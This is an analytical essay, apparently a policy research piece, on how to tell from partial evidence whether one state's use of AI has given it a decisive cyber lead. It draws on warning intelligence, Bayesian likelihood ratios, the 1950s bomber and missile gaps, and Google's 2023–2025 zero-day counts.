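# Leading Indicators That a State's AI Use Has Opened a Decisive Cyber Gap

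## What would count as a decisive cyber gap between states?

States break into one another's computers to read secrets, prepare sabotage and sometimes carry it out. A shortage of skilled people has long limited the harder operations, but AI models can now do part of the skilled work. One state might therefore use AI to open a decisive cyber gap, meaning a lead in cyber capability large, exclusive and lasting enough that rivals cannot offset it before it changes what a state can achieve. Because governments keep their capabilities secret, outsiders would have to infer such a gap from partial signs, and they first need to define what they are looking for.

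### How a state breaks into a network

Suppose an intelligence service wants to read a foreign transport ministry's mail and keep open the option of disrupting the country's railways. The service's staff map the ministry's systems and learn what software runs on them. They then look for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make the software do something its makers did not intend. Code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day if the service strikes before a patch is publicly available. It is an n-day if it is already public, usually with a patch available, but the ministry has not updated its machines.

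Once inside, the operators move to other machines, hide their presence, copy emails and perhaps leave code that could later stop trains. They may do the same to ministries elsewhere. A series of intrusions with a common purpose is called a campaign. Months later, a technician notices odd traffic. Investigators compare the code, servers and timing with earlier cases to judge who carried out the operation. This judgement is called an attribution, and they give it with a stated degree of confidence.

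AI helps at many of these steps, though unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites AI companies' findings that state-linked and criminal groups use models to translate technical sources, analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, evade detection and write code for hacking tools. The same skills help defenders. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

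Other steps are hard to speed up. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that attackers do some things slowly to avoid suspicion, and that the accounts and false identities behind an operation take time to establish. The largest change could be in labour. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and that AI that ran the whole sequence could remove that bottleneck.

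### Four tests

A state can lead in all this without the lead mattering much. Whether the lead is decisive depends on how large and exclusive it is, how long it lasts, and how usable it is for a political or military end.

The size of a cyber gap is the difference between what each side can do to the other, and comparing their AI models is a poor way to measure it. Lohn points out that a better model brings no benefit when an inferior one can do the task, and a cheap model may win where volume decides the contest. No attacker, however intelligent, can guess a random password faster than its computing power allows, or directly break software that has a sound mathematical proof of security, though it may still attack the assumptions behind the proof.

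Exclusivity looks more attainable than it once did. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, describes frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given date, as the business of a few firms concentrated in one or two jurisdictions. Lohn considers it plausible that a government could lead in offensive cyber work without leading in AI, by combining a model that others also have with classified data and tools. Theft could undermine either advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if well-resourced states can steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, rivals may always catch up, provided they have the skill to use and improve what they took. Stolen weights would not include the classified tools, but a thief who can take the weights may well be able to take the tools too.

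The most serious doubts are about how long a gap would last, and Lohn's review covers them most fully. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had compiled. For each, Lohn asked what would change as AI went from fallible assistant to reliable independent worker, then to expert, then to the limits of what is possible. The 44 effects Lohn expects have no common direction, and Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary.

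One of the 48 propositions is that superiority in cyberspace is fleeting, and Lohn expects AI to make it more fleeting. Systems will change faster, and the country with the best AI may be only a few innovations away from obsolescence. A state that excels because it has many experts loses that advantage once others can run models of comparable skill. A related proposition is that offensive capabilities are transitory, since one simple change by a defender can make an exploit useless.

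But Lohn notes in the same review that attackers who can make new exploits when they need them have less reason to worry when old ones stop working. Each exploit may work for only days while the ability to replace it lasts for years. The important question is therefore how long an advantage in the resources used to make exploits (models, computing power, private data, staff) lasts, and "fleeting" is a weaker objection to a lead in production than to a lead in stockpiles. How long the lead must last depends on its purpose. A surprise attack might need a week of advantage, while coercing a rival over trade or territory could take years.

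Past cyber leads have tended to fall short on usability. States have nearly always used cyber weapons tactically, despite their reputation as strategic instruments, Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, written for the research organisation RAND. Attackers could not predict effects with confidence, struggled with complex classification rules and lacked enough experts to work at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the standard example of the older pattern. CNAS judges that cyberattacks played a relatively modest role in it, although many specialists had predicted a sweeping cyber offensive.

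Coercion is also difficult because a state that describes its cyber weapon in any detail tells the rival what to fix, whereas a nuclear missile can have a political effect without being launched. Being first may not help much either. In the Senate testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) drew on the history of military innovation to suggest that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough.

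### Cyberspace superiority and decisive strategic advantage

A decisive cyber gap has to outlast a single episode, or else make that one episode settle something important. Cyberspace superiority, a similar-sounding US military term, can be a lower bar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) defines it as a degree of dominance that lets a force, along with related land, air, maritime and space forces, operate securely and reliably "at a given time and place without prohibitive interference". An air force that blinds a radar network for one night while keeping its own systems running meets that definition. Older U.S. Air Force doctrine, also titled *Cyberspace Operations*, allows for superiority that is local and brief as well as broad and enduring.

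The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wrote that permanent global superiority "is not possible due to the complexity of cyberspace", and that even local superiority may be impractical. Their reasons were that private owners hold large parts of the network, barriers to entry are low, many actors take part, and technology spreads unpredictably. This does not rule out a decisive gap, which need not be permanent or global. The same conditions still make exclusivity less likely, although the manual predates today's AI and the Pentagon has since issued newer doctrine. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) covers that doctrine.

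Writers on advanced AI use a far stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, a definition that comes up in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on his book. Cyber operations are one possible route to such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists cyberwarfare capable of completely disabling retaliation among the capabilities that believers in such an advantage expect. Mitre describes a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back by cyber means.

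Size and exclusivity do not settle whether a gap is decisive. In the reading group, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs while it alone had them. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Neither claim can be tested, but both concern whether an advantage is usable against a rival that can absorb damage.

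A decisive cyber gap requires much less than world domination. A state would have one if it could stall a rival's mobilisation for two weeks and take a disputed island in that time. The rival can therefore close the gap by becoming able to withstand the leader's attacks, even if it can't match them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this kind of resilience for AI infrastructure, as an alternative to an all-out race for a first-mover advantage.

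### Attackers can gain everywhere while no state gains on another

Much discussion of AI and hacking concerns the offence-defence balance, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. People can easily mistake a shift in that balance for one country's lead. In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Healey (2021) separates five scales for judging who is ahead, from the defence of a single computer up to all attackers against all defenders, and rivalry between two states has its own scale.

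The log4j flaw of December 2021 was in a software component on hundreds of millions of devices. Curious hackers and criminals exploited it first. By Healey's account, spies and military hackers from countries including China, Iran, North Korea and Turkey then did the same. Attackers gained on defenders across the internet that month, but the episode did not put any of these states ahead of the others.

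AI could produce the same pattern for longer. CNAS argues that if the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to use them on everything they must protect, while attackers can still afford to use them against one part of it. That would help every attacker with the money to run them. Diffusion, the spread of a capability to many actors, may also shrink the gap between states even as attacks multiply. This could happen once developers release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's oversight.

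A general shift gives one state a lead when access is uneven. *Sovereign by necessity?* draws on the scholar Rebecca Slayton's point that the balance depends on what it costs each actor to build and manage its organisation's capability. A state with cheap access to the best models, and an organisation able to use them, gains more from the same technology than a state without. That lead may still be ordinary, as when a country steals twice as many documents as its rival. It becomes decisive when the rival loses an option it used to have, such as moving troops on schedule or refusing a demand.

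### What AI does to the visibility of a lead

Another of the 48 propositions is that cyber capabilities are hard to observe directly. Lohn notes that attack code does not show up in satellite images. AI could make these capabilities easier or harder to observe, depending on who runs the models. Attackers who must send requests to a company's servers leave records that the company can inspect, while attackers who have their own models leave no such records.

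AI could make warning harder by speeding up intrusions. Today some of the best evidence comes from inside victims' networks, where states place tools well before any crisis because breaking in takes so long. Lohn reasons that if AI shortens this work enough, attackers can wait until they need access, and the early traces will disappear. Attribution may also become harder, since a script that the same model would write for both Russian and Chinese operators does little to distinguish them. Motives, server ownership and leaders' communications would still give clues.

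A state that can obtain the same models as its rival can use them to attack its own networks and find out how exposed it is. This test understates the danger if the rival has private data or better tools, so it is least reliable when there is a real gap.

### Two invented cases

An observer can learn little about a cyber gap from counting exploits without some idea of how many are enough to open a critical system. Suppose two states' networks are equally exposed, and each exploit has an independent 5% chance of opening a given critical system, so that *n* exploits open it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If one state has 500 exploits and its rival has 50, the leader gets in virtually always and the rival gets in 92% of the time, a difference of about eight percentage points. If they have 50 and 5, the ratio is the same, but the chances are 92% and 23%.

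Real exploits are not independent, because one patch or new monitoring tool can make several useless at once. A larger stock is then more useful as a supply of replacements, which helps the leader's advantage last. But it doesn't prevent retaliation, since the rival can still enter the leader's power grid nine times in ten. The lead is therefore large but not decisive, unless the leader can disable the rival's ability to retaliate in the first strike or only wants to spy.

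Now suppose a state has 50 exploits and its own networks have become very hard to enter, while its rival's networks are as exposed as before. If each of the rival's exploits has a 0.1% chance of working, the rival gets in about 5% of the time with 50 exploits and about 39% with 500. The hardened state still gets in 92% of the time. Its advantage over its rival is larger than that of the state with the huge arsenal.

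Whether a state's defensive advantage is exclusive depends on how it hardened its systems. If its AI systems found flaws in widely used software and the makers issued patches, its rival can install them too. The state keeps an advantage only to the extent that it comes from private code, careful configuration or faster updating. That extent may be large, since organisations have historically taken much longer to install patches than vendors took to write them. Such an advantage may also last longer than an exploit, because repelling an attack can permanently improve the defence. Breadth is the hardest condition to meet, because a country is not hardened if its ministries are secure but a privately owned power company is still vulnerable.

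If this state meets that condition, it can threaten its rival or move conventional forces with little fear of disruption in return. It may have the decisive gap that the state with 500 exploits lacks. Its output signs (evidence from the operations themselves, such as attacks, victims and their timing) would be those of a middling cyber power.

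## When is a sign good evidence of a lead?

A decisive gap can look ordinary from outside, so an observer needs to know whether a sign would appear early enough to matter and how much more likely it would be if a gap existed than if it didn't. Intelligence services worked on both problems for decades before AI was involved, because surprise attacks had badly harmed their countries.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

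Economists sort statistics by when they change. Building permits tend to fall before a recession, industrial production falls during it, and long-term unemployment often keeps rising after it ends. Signs of a cyber gap can be sorted the same way. A leading indicator appears before the gap has had its main effects, a coincident indicator appears during them, and a lagging indicator appears afterwards. If a military cyber command acquired a large computing cluster and priority access to a frontier model, that would be a leading indicator, because its staff would still need time to put them to use in operations. A jump in the number of rival ministries it had hacked would be a coincident indicator. An indictment naming its officers three years later would be a lagging indicator.

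Input signs (evidence of resources going into cyber operations) tend to come earlier than output signs, but not always. A victim may find an intrusion some time after it happens, and the public may hear of it later still. If a state plants tools in a rival's ports before a war, the rival gets no warning unless it finds them before the fighting starts.

American warning analysts once sorted the preparations they watched for into long-range, intermediate and short-range. They gave this up because the real sequence varied too much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, so anyone who took their arrival as a sign of attack within days would have expected the invasion three months too early.

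How early a sign must come depends on how long the response takes. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1987) distinguishes strategic warning, which leaves leaders time for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or too close to call off. Six months' notice of a cyber gap would be strategic warning for a ministry that needs to replace its mail servers, but it might be too late for a country that needs to rebuild its power grid's control systems.

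### Signals, noise and lists

The modern study of warning starts with Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, described the evidence of the Japanese attack as signals amid noise, meaning other evidence that pointed elsewhere. In 1941 the signals were scattered across several government agencies. Some were lost among signs that Japan would advance south or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy kept some from people who could have used them. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. A cyber analyst who has spent a career studying spectacular break-ins may similarly have trouble noticing that a state has become very hard to break into.

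Silence can also be a signal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models the Pearl Harbor case and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread.

Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US Defense Department for 30 years, writes that in the late 1940s, during cold war crises such as the Berlin blockade, American agencies began to list the steps a hostile state would probably take before it attacked. Each expected step was an indicator, and evidence that the step was happening was an indication. After North Korea's surprise attack in June 1950, an interagency Watch Committee, which lasted 25 years, met at least weekly to review the evidence.

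A list of signs drawn up in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever happened was a sign, and it also shows which expected steps are missing. But it doesn't show how much each sign should count. Grabo thought that warning failed more often because of poor analysis than because of a lack of information, and that plentiful evidence could even make people doubt that an attack was coming, since they would expect a real surprise attack to be less obvious.

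Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, gives a test for how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls evidence diagnostic if it helps tell one explanation from another. A high temperature, for example, helps a doctor see that a patient is ill but hardly helps identify the illness.

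Heuer lists competing explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits every explanation. For a reported cyber gap, the explanations might be that one state has pulled ahead, that many states have improved together, or that defenders have become better at noticing attacks. A rise in detected attacks fits all three, so it is poor evidence for any of them. Heuer advises analysts to look for evidence that would rule out an explanation, because it is easy to compile a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable theory.

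The chapter also distinguishes unproved hypotheses from disproved ones. In 1998, American intelligence saw no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but it did. Heuer argues that analysts who find no evidence for a hypothesis should ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true. Analysts face the same difficulty when a state hides a cyber lead.

### Working out how far a sign should move an opinion

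Diagnosticity can be expressed as a number, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a sign is if the gap exists than if it does not. Zlotnick (1972), in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes CIA research that used this ratio to update analysts' estimates. The rule is

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the new evidence arrives. If a state is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is about to invade as when it isn't, a report of such a move doubles the odds of invasion.

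The figures in these examples are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a cyber gap. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a state has a decisive gap. The state's attacks then surge. The observer thinks a surge is 80% likely if there is a gap and 40% likely if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. The gap very probably still doesn't exist, even though a surge is what one would expect if it did.

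Now suppose the state breaks into several unrelated, well-defended systems within a week, and no other state manages anything similar. Say this is 50% likely if there is a gap and 5% likely if there isn't. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 19 and the probability rises to about 34%. Half of real gaps would not produce this sign, but it is much better evidence than the surge because it would rarely appear without a gap.

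The absence of a surge would be stronger evidence against a gap than the absence of the week of break-ins. The chance of seeing no surge is 20% with a gap and 60% without one, so seeing none would lower the probability of a gap from 5% to 1.7%. If the week of break-ins didn't happen, the probability would fall only to 2.7%. Both of these lower probabilities assume that the leading state isn't holding back or concealing its work.

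An observer who watches many signs needs to count the ones that do not appear. If twenty independent signs each have a 5% chance of appearing in a given year even when there is no gap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An alarming article about that sign would be misleading unless it mentioned the other nineteen.

Observers who agree on the strength of a sign can still disagree about whether there is a gap, because they may start with different beliefs. After seeing a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10, an observer who initially put the probability of a gap at 1% would raise it to about 9%, while one who started at 20% would raise it to about 71%.

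The CIA met this problem in 1967 when it replayed the Cuban missile crisis, as Zlotnick describes in *A Theorem for Prediction*. The replay started with odds, as of January 1962, of ten to one against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Later evidence moved the odds to three to one against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. The evidence had multiplied the odds of a shipment by ten, so an analyst who began at a hundred to one against would have ended at ten to one against. Zlotnick suggests that when analysts have few items of evidence, they might do best to report how far the odds have moved. This would also suit claims about cyber gaps, because hardly anyone has good grounds for a starting figure.

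People relying on intuition tend to revise their estimates too little in response to new evidence. In experiments at the University of Michigan, participants judged how strongly each event in an invented crisis pointed to war. When their judgements of the individual events implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically estimated odds of only 2 to 1. Bayes' rule corrects for this caution, but it can't correct a bad estimate of the likelihood ratio. A later CIA trial on the Middle East, described in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, left its analysts with reservations about the method.

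The reports may also be wrong. When a report might be a pure fabrication, Zlotnick's model discounts it by raising its likelihood ratio to the power of its reliability, a number between zero and one. A report with a ratio of 10 and a reliability of 0.5 has an effective ratio of about 3.2, which would raise the observer's probability of a lead from 5% to about 14% instead of 34%. Zlotnick warns against letting a belief about the hypothesis affect the reliability score. In cyber matters, this could happen through attribution. If investigators blame a brilliant intrusion on a state because they already think it is ahead, they cannot then count the intrusion as evidence that it is ahead.

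### Three signs may amount to one

Suppose three signs appear together, each with a likelihood ratio of 2: more zero-day attacks, more campaigns at once, and faster exploitation of newly disclosed flaws. The ratios multiply to 8 if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether a gap exists, seeing one sign doesn't make the others more or less likely. The probability of a gap then rises from 5% (odds of 1:19) to about 30% (odds of 8:19).

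But all three signs might have one common cause, such as the release of better public models. In the extreme case, they always appear together. Once the observer has seen one, the other two are certain to follow whether or not there is a gap, so each of those two has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of a gap stays at 9.5%.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Zlotnick explains why with the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour. "No invasion" covers two hypotheses: the large country applies heavy pressure short of war, or it leaves its neighbour alone. By the time troops move to the border, the earlier threats have already made it implausible that the large country will leave its neighbour alone. Troop movements are almost as likely under heavy pressure as under invasion, so they hardly change the odds of an invasion.

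"No gap" also covers two cases: either diffusion has given many actors the new capability, or little has changed. Suppose that, if there is no gap, the chance of diffusion is one in three. Suppose also that each of the three signs is 80% likely under a gap, 80% likely under diffusion and 20% likely if little has changed. Averaged over the two no-gap cases, the first sign is 40% likely, as before, and raises the observer's probability of a gap from 5% to 9.5%. The second raises it only to 12.3% and the third to 13.3%. No number of further signs of this kind could raise it above 13.6%, because they can rule out the case in which little has changed but are equally likely under a gap and under diffusion.

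At that point, a sign that diffusion wouldn't produce is better evidence of a gap than any amount of extra activity. If the week of break-ins into well-defended systems is 50% likely if there is a gap and 5% likely if there isn't, seeing it would raise the probability of a gap from 13.3% to about 60%.

Repeated reporting can create the same illusion. More than 200 agent and refugee reports alleged missiles in Cuba before 1962, and aerial photography confirmed none of them. In its replay, the CIA's rule was to count each event as one piece of evidence, however many reports described it. If five security firms publish on the same intrusion, their reports may make it more certain that the intrusion happened, but they are not evidence of five intrusions.

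Evidence also becomes less reliable over time. A government's promise in June is weaker evidence of its policy by October, and Zlotnick concludes that analysts must recheck whether old evidence still holds. A lead in access to AI models may disappear sooner than most policies change.

Input signs can cause a gap as well as reflect one, which makes them harder to weigh. Zlotnick gives a parallel example in President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Kennedy presumably meant the warnings to make missiles less likely, but a mechanical analyst might raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. For causal evidence, Zlotnick recommends starting from even odds and directly estimating what the odds would be after learning the evidence. A new computing cluster for a cyber command might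 justify a sizeable shift if the command had been short of computing power, but very little if it had been short of people who knew the target systems.

### Measuring attackers against defenders

*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025), from Columbia University, sets out the most developed public framework for reading cyber statistics. It sorts indicators under threat, vulnerability and consequence, and describes what defenders would expect to observe under each heading if the advantage were shifting toward them. The first two columns below summarise the framework, and the third adds what one would need to compare two states.

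| Heading | Expected if defenders are gaining | Needed to compare two states |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers turn to harder methods, rebuild their infrastructure often and lose their footholds sooner | The same measures for each state's own hacking units |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer severe flaws, and users patch sooner | The exposure of each state's ministries, forces and essential services |
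| Consequence | Incidents are fewer and less costly, and fewer of them affect national security | The harm that each state has done to the other |

Healey and Jain's answer in July 2025 was mixed. The security company Mandiant reported that organisations took about a dozen days to detect and eject intruders, down from more than 400 in 2011. Veracode, which scans software for flaws, found that 52% of applications were free of the most critical common web flaws, up from 32% in 2020. But the research firm Cyentia found that companies were reporting 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008. Healey and Jain suggest that better defence may drive out weak attackers and leave fewer but more dangerous ones.

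The meaning of a rise in zero-day attacks depends on the question being asked. Healey and Jain list such a rise among the things to expect when defenders are doing well, because quick patching makes old flaws useless and forces attackers to find new ones. It could also mean that a state has a machine for finding flaws, or only that investigators are catching more attacks.

*Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024), an earlier set of slides from the project, acknowledges that many of the indicators are ambiguous alone but argues that they are meaningful when grouped. This is reasonable if the grouped indicators have different causes. The slides also recommend checking whether different sources report the same trend. Such agreement is good evidence that the trend is real, but it doesn't show what is causing it.

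The framework's main limitation for judging a gap between states is that it deliberately measures all attackers against all defenders worldwide, and that balance can shift without putting any state ahead. The global total could also fall while one state advanced, if criminals were giving up faster than that state was growing.

Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, discusses a related problem: how to measure whether the United States is deterring Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Each adversary would probably need its own chart, and companies and governments are reluctant to share the necessary data. Even a good chart would show only correlation. Comparing states is harder still, because it requires records of what each did to the other, and one state's best operations may be the ones its rival never found.

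### Two gaps that were not there

During the 1950s the United States twice wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in strategic weapons. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, foreign observers saw two formations of new M-4 jet bombers, which NATO called Bisons. By the usual account, ten aircraft flew over, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28 bombers when there were only 18. Analysts combined such sightings with high estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and by 1956 American projections allowed for as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960.

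The U.S. Air Force wanted more bombers, so it had reason to favour the high figures for the Soviet fleet. Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956. That July, American U-2 spy planes began to fly over the Soviet Union, and their first photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons. The Soviet Union eventually built only about a hundred Bisons.

The missile gap rested on better evidence. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both events were strong evidence that Soviet engineers could build such a missile, but weak evidence of how many they had built. Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of this uncertainty by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American estimates held that the Soviet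 Union could have 500 of them within a few years.

The belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles supported the Air Force's case for more of them, gave John Kennedy a theme for the 1960 presidential campaign, and let Khrushchev bargain over Berlin with a force that hardly existed. Corona, a satellite that first returned film of Soviet territory in August 1960, helped correct the belief. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was lower still, and the United States was ahead.

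The fly-past was weak evidence of a large bomber force. A country with hundreds of bombers might well stage one, but so might a country with 18 that wanted to seem stronger, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Counting the same aircraft twice was a separate error, because it treated one piece of evidence as two. Khrushchev's boasts deserved little weight for the same reason as the fly-past, and so did the claims of people who would have asked for money whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead. An interested witness may still be right, though, and the Soviet Union had in fact built the rocket.

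Photographs ended the arguments over the bomber gap and the missile gap. Bombers need runways and early missiles needed large launch sites, so analysts could count them in photographs. Exploits can't be counted that way, so a mistaken belief in a cyber gap could outlast the one in a missile gap, which persisted for about four years.

### False alarms and late warnings

False alarms waste money and can also provoke the rival. False belief in a missile gap encouraged an American build-up that left the Soviet Union far behind, and many historians count that inferiority among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. A state that wrongly believed its rival had a cyber lead might plant sabotage tools in the rival's power grid as insurance. The rival would find some of them and could conclude that the state was preparing to attack.

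False alarms also make later warnings harder to believe. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When the signs returned in October, its leaders hesitated, and Egypt and Syria attacked before Israel had called up its reserves. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the U.S. Army War College, uses that war and Pearl Harbor to argue that planners who wait for certainty invite disaster. It describes a group of officers who spent more than 90 minutes trying to define an unmistakable sign of coming war and disputing each other's definitions.

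The record makes it hard to say which error is more common, because the predicted disaster doesn't occur after a false alarm or after a warning that helped prevent it. Grabo observes that one can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues for judging warnings on a scale from full success to complete failure. For example, a warning about a cyber gap could be right that AI had changed the contest but wrong about which state had benefited.

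How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the response being considered. Let *p* be the probability that the gap is real, *B* the harm that a timely response would prevent if it is, and *C* the loss from responding if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the preventable harm is nine times the loss from a needless response, the threshold is 10%. A sign that raised the observer's estimate of *p* from 5% to 9.5% would fall just short, and one that raised it to 34% would be more than enough.

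Faster patching and spare control systems for the railways have a very low threshold, because they help against criminals and ordinary spies even if no state has a gap. A government could reasonably start on them at a probability of 5%, before any sign appears. A crash programme to build offensive weapons wastes far more if the alarm is false. If its *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%. The three signs with a ratio of 2 would not together raise the probability that far, even if they were fully independent.

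## Would a surge in state-linked zero-day attacks reveal a lead?

Working zero-days have traditionally been scarce because someone has to find a flaw that the product's makers missed, and every use risks exposing it. If AI gave one state a large supply, its zero-day attacks might surge, and the counts that security companies publish might show this. But those counts include only the attacks that investigators find, so they depend on detection as well as on the number of attacks.

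### How a zero-day enters the statistics

In the summer of 2025, criminals broke into companies through Oracle's E-Business Suite, software that large organisations use to run their finances and supplies. By 9 August at the latest they were using a flaw that had no patch, and suspicious activity went back to 10 July. Google's investigators began to track the extortion campaign only in late September, when the criminals emailed executives at numerous companies claiming to have stolen the companies' data. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-days, includes the case (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

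A zero-day appears in a country's tally only after someone detects an attack that used it and identifies the flaw, the software's maker discloses the flaw, and investigators attribute the attack. Many zero-days never get through all these steps. A spy who copies a ministry's mail has good reason to keep quiet, unlike the Oracle thieves, who revealed themselves by making demands.

Disclosure can fail too. SonicWall, which makes remote-access equipment, silently patched one serious flaw in March 2024 without giving it an entry in CVE, the standard public list of software flaws. A count based on that list would miss it. Every zero-day in Google's 2025 data has a patch, so the data leave out any flaw that attackers were still using undetected. The total for a past year can also grow as investigators discover old intrusions.

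### Tripled use can leave the count unchanged

The number of zero-days that investigators can be expected to publish under one state's name is

observed count = zero-days used × chance of detection × chance of attribution

where detection includes the disclosure that follows it. Suppose a state uses 60 zero-days in a year, investigators detect 30% of them, and they attribute half of those they detect. They find 18 and publish 9 under the state's name. The next year AI helps the state to use 180, but detection falls to 10%. Investigators again find 18 and publish 9. The state has tripled its use of zero-days, and the table looks the same.

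A state can reduce the chance that each exploit is exposed without getting better at hiding, by using each one on fewer victims. Suppose investigators have a 3.5% chance of noticing any one intrusion. If the state has 60 exploits and uses each on ten victims, each exploit has a 30% chance of exposure, because 1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 0.30. If it has 180 exploits and uses each on three victims, that chance falls to 10%. Investigators would expect to find about 18 exploits in either case, although the number of victims falls slightly, from 600 to 540. The number of exploits found depends more on how many intrusions the state carries out than on how many exploits it has, so a state could acquire far more exploits without causing a surge in detections if it didn't also attack more victims.

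A surge can also appear without a lead if investigators get better at detecting or attributing attacks. If a state uses 60 zero-days a year and investigators attribute half of those they detect, raising the detection rate from 30% to 60% doubles the published count from 9 to 18. Similarly, if investigators detect 20 zero-days in each of two years but attribute a quarter of them in the first year and half in the second, the count rises from 5 to 10.

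### Google's counts for 2023 to 2025

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the annual range of 60 to 100 that Google had recorded over the previous four years. Chinese espionage groups used more of them than any other state's groups, as they had for nearly a decade.

| Year | All zero-days | Attributed to China-linked espionage groups | Attributed to criminals seeking money |
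|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | at least 10 | 9 |

The China-linked count doubled in 2025, but the criminals' count fell and recovered in almost the same way, and so, less steeply, did the total. Something that affects all attackers could explain this, such as a change in how well investigators detect and attribute intrusions, or more flaws in products that both spies and criminals attack. The numbers are too small to prove a common cause, but the similar pattern makes a sudden advance in Chinese capability a less plausible explanation for the doubling.

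Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days it says were exploited in 2025. It attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which make and sell spyware, 15 to state espionage groups and 9 to criminals, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). This was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to the vendors than to traditional state groups. Google engineer Clement Lecigne told The Record that most of these vendors "primarily sell to nation-states".

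Some of the 18 were therefore probably state operations counted under another heading. A government can buy zero-day attacks without having any AI programme, and an increase in its spying might appear only in the vendors' total. The 48 unattributed zero-days could include even more state operations. If China-linked groups used the same share of these as of the attributed ones, they used about 11 more, which would bring their total among detected zero-days to about 21.

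The count is also least reliable for the products that state groups target most. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to these groups were in edge devices and security appliances, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet. Most edge devices cannot run the monitoring software that catches intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low.

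A fall in the count can be hard to interpret. Web browsers, for example, accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Google's analysts see this as a sign that browser hardening is working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if the rate of attacks hadn't changed.

Better defences can also raise the count. As phones have become harder to break into, some attackers have had to chain three or more flaws to reach one goal, and Google counts each flaw separately. Its researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one flaw in a chain. Partly for these reasons, zero-days in mobile devices rose from 9 to 15 that year.

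### Is a rise from 5 to 10 more than luck?

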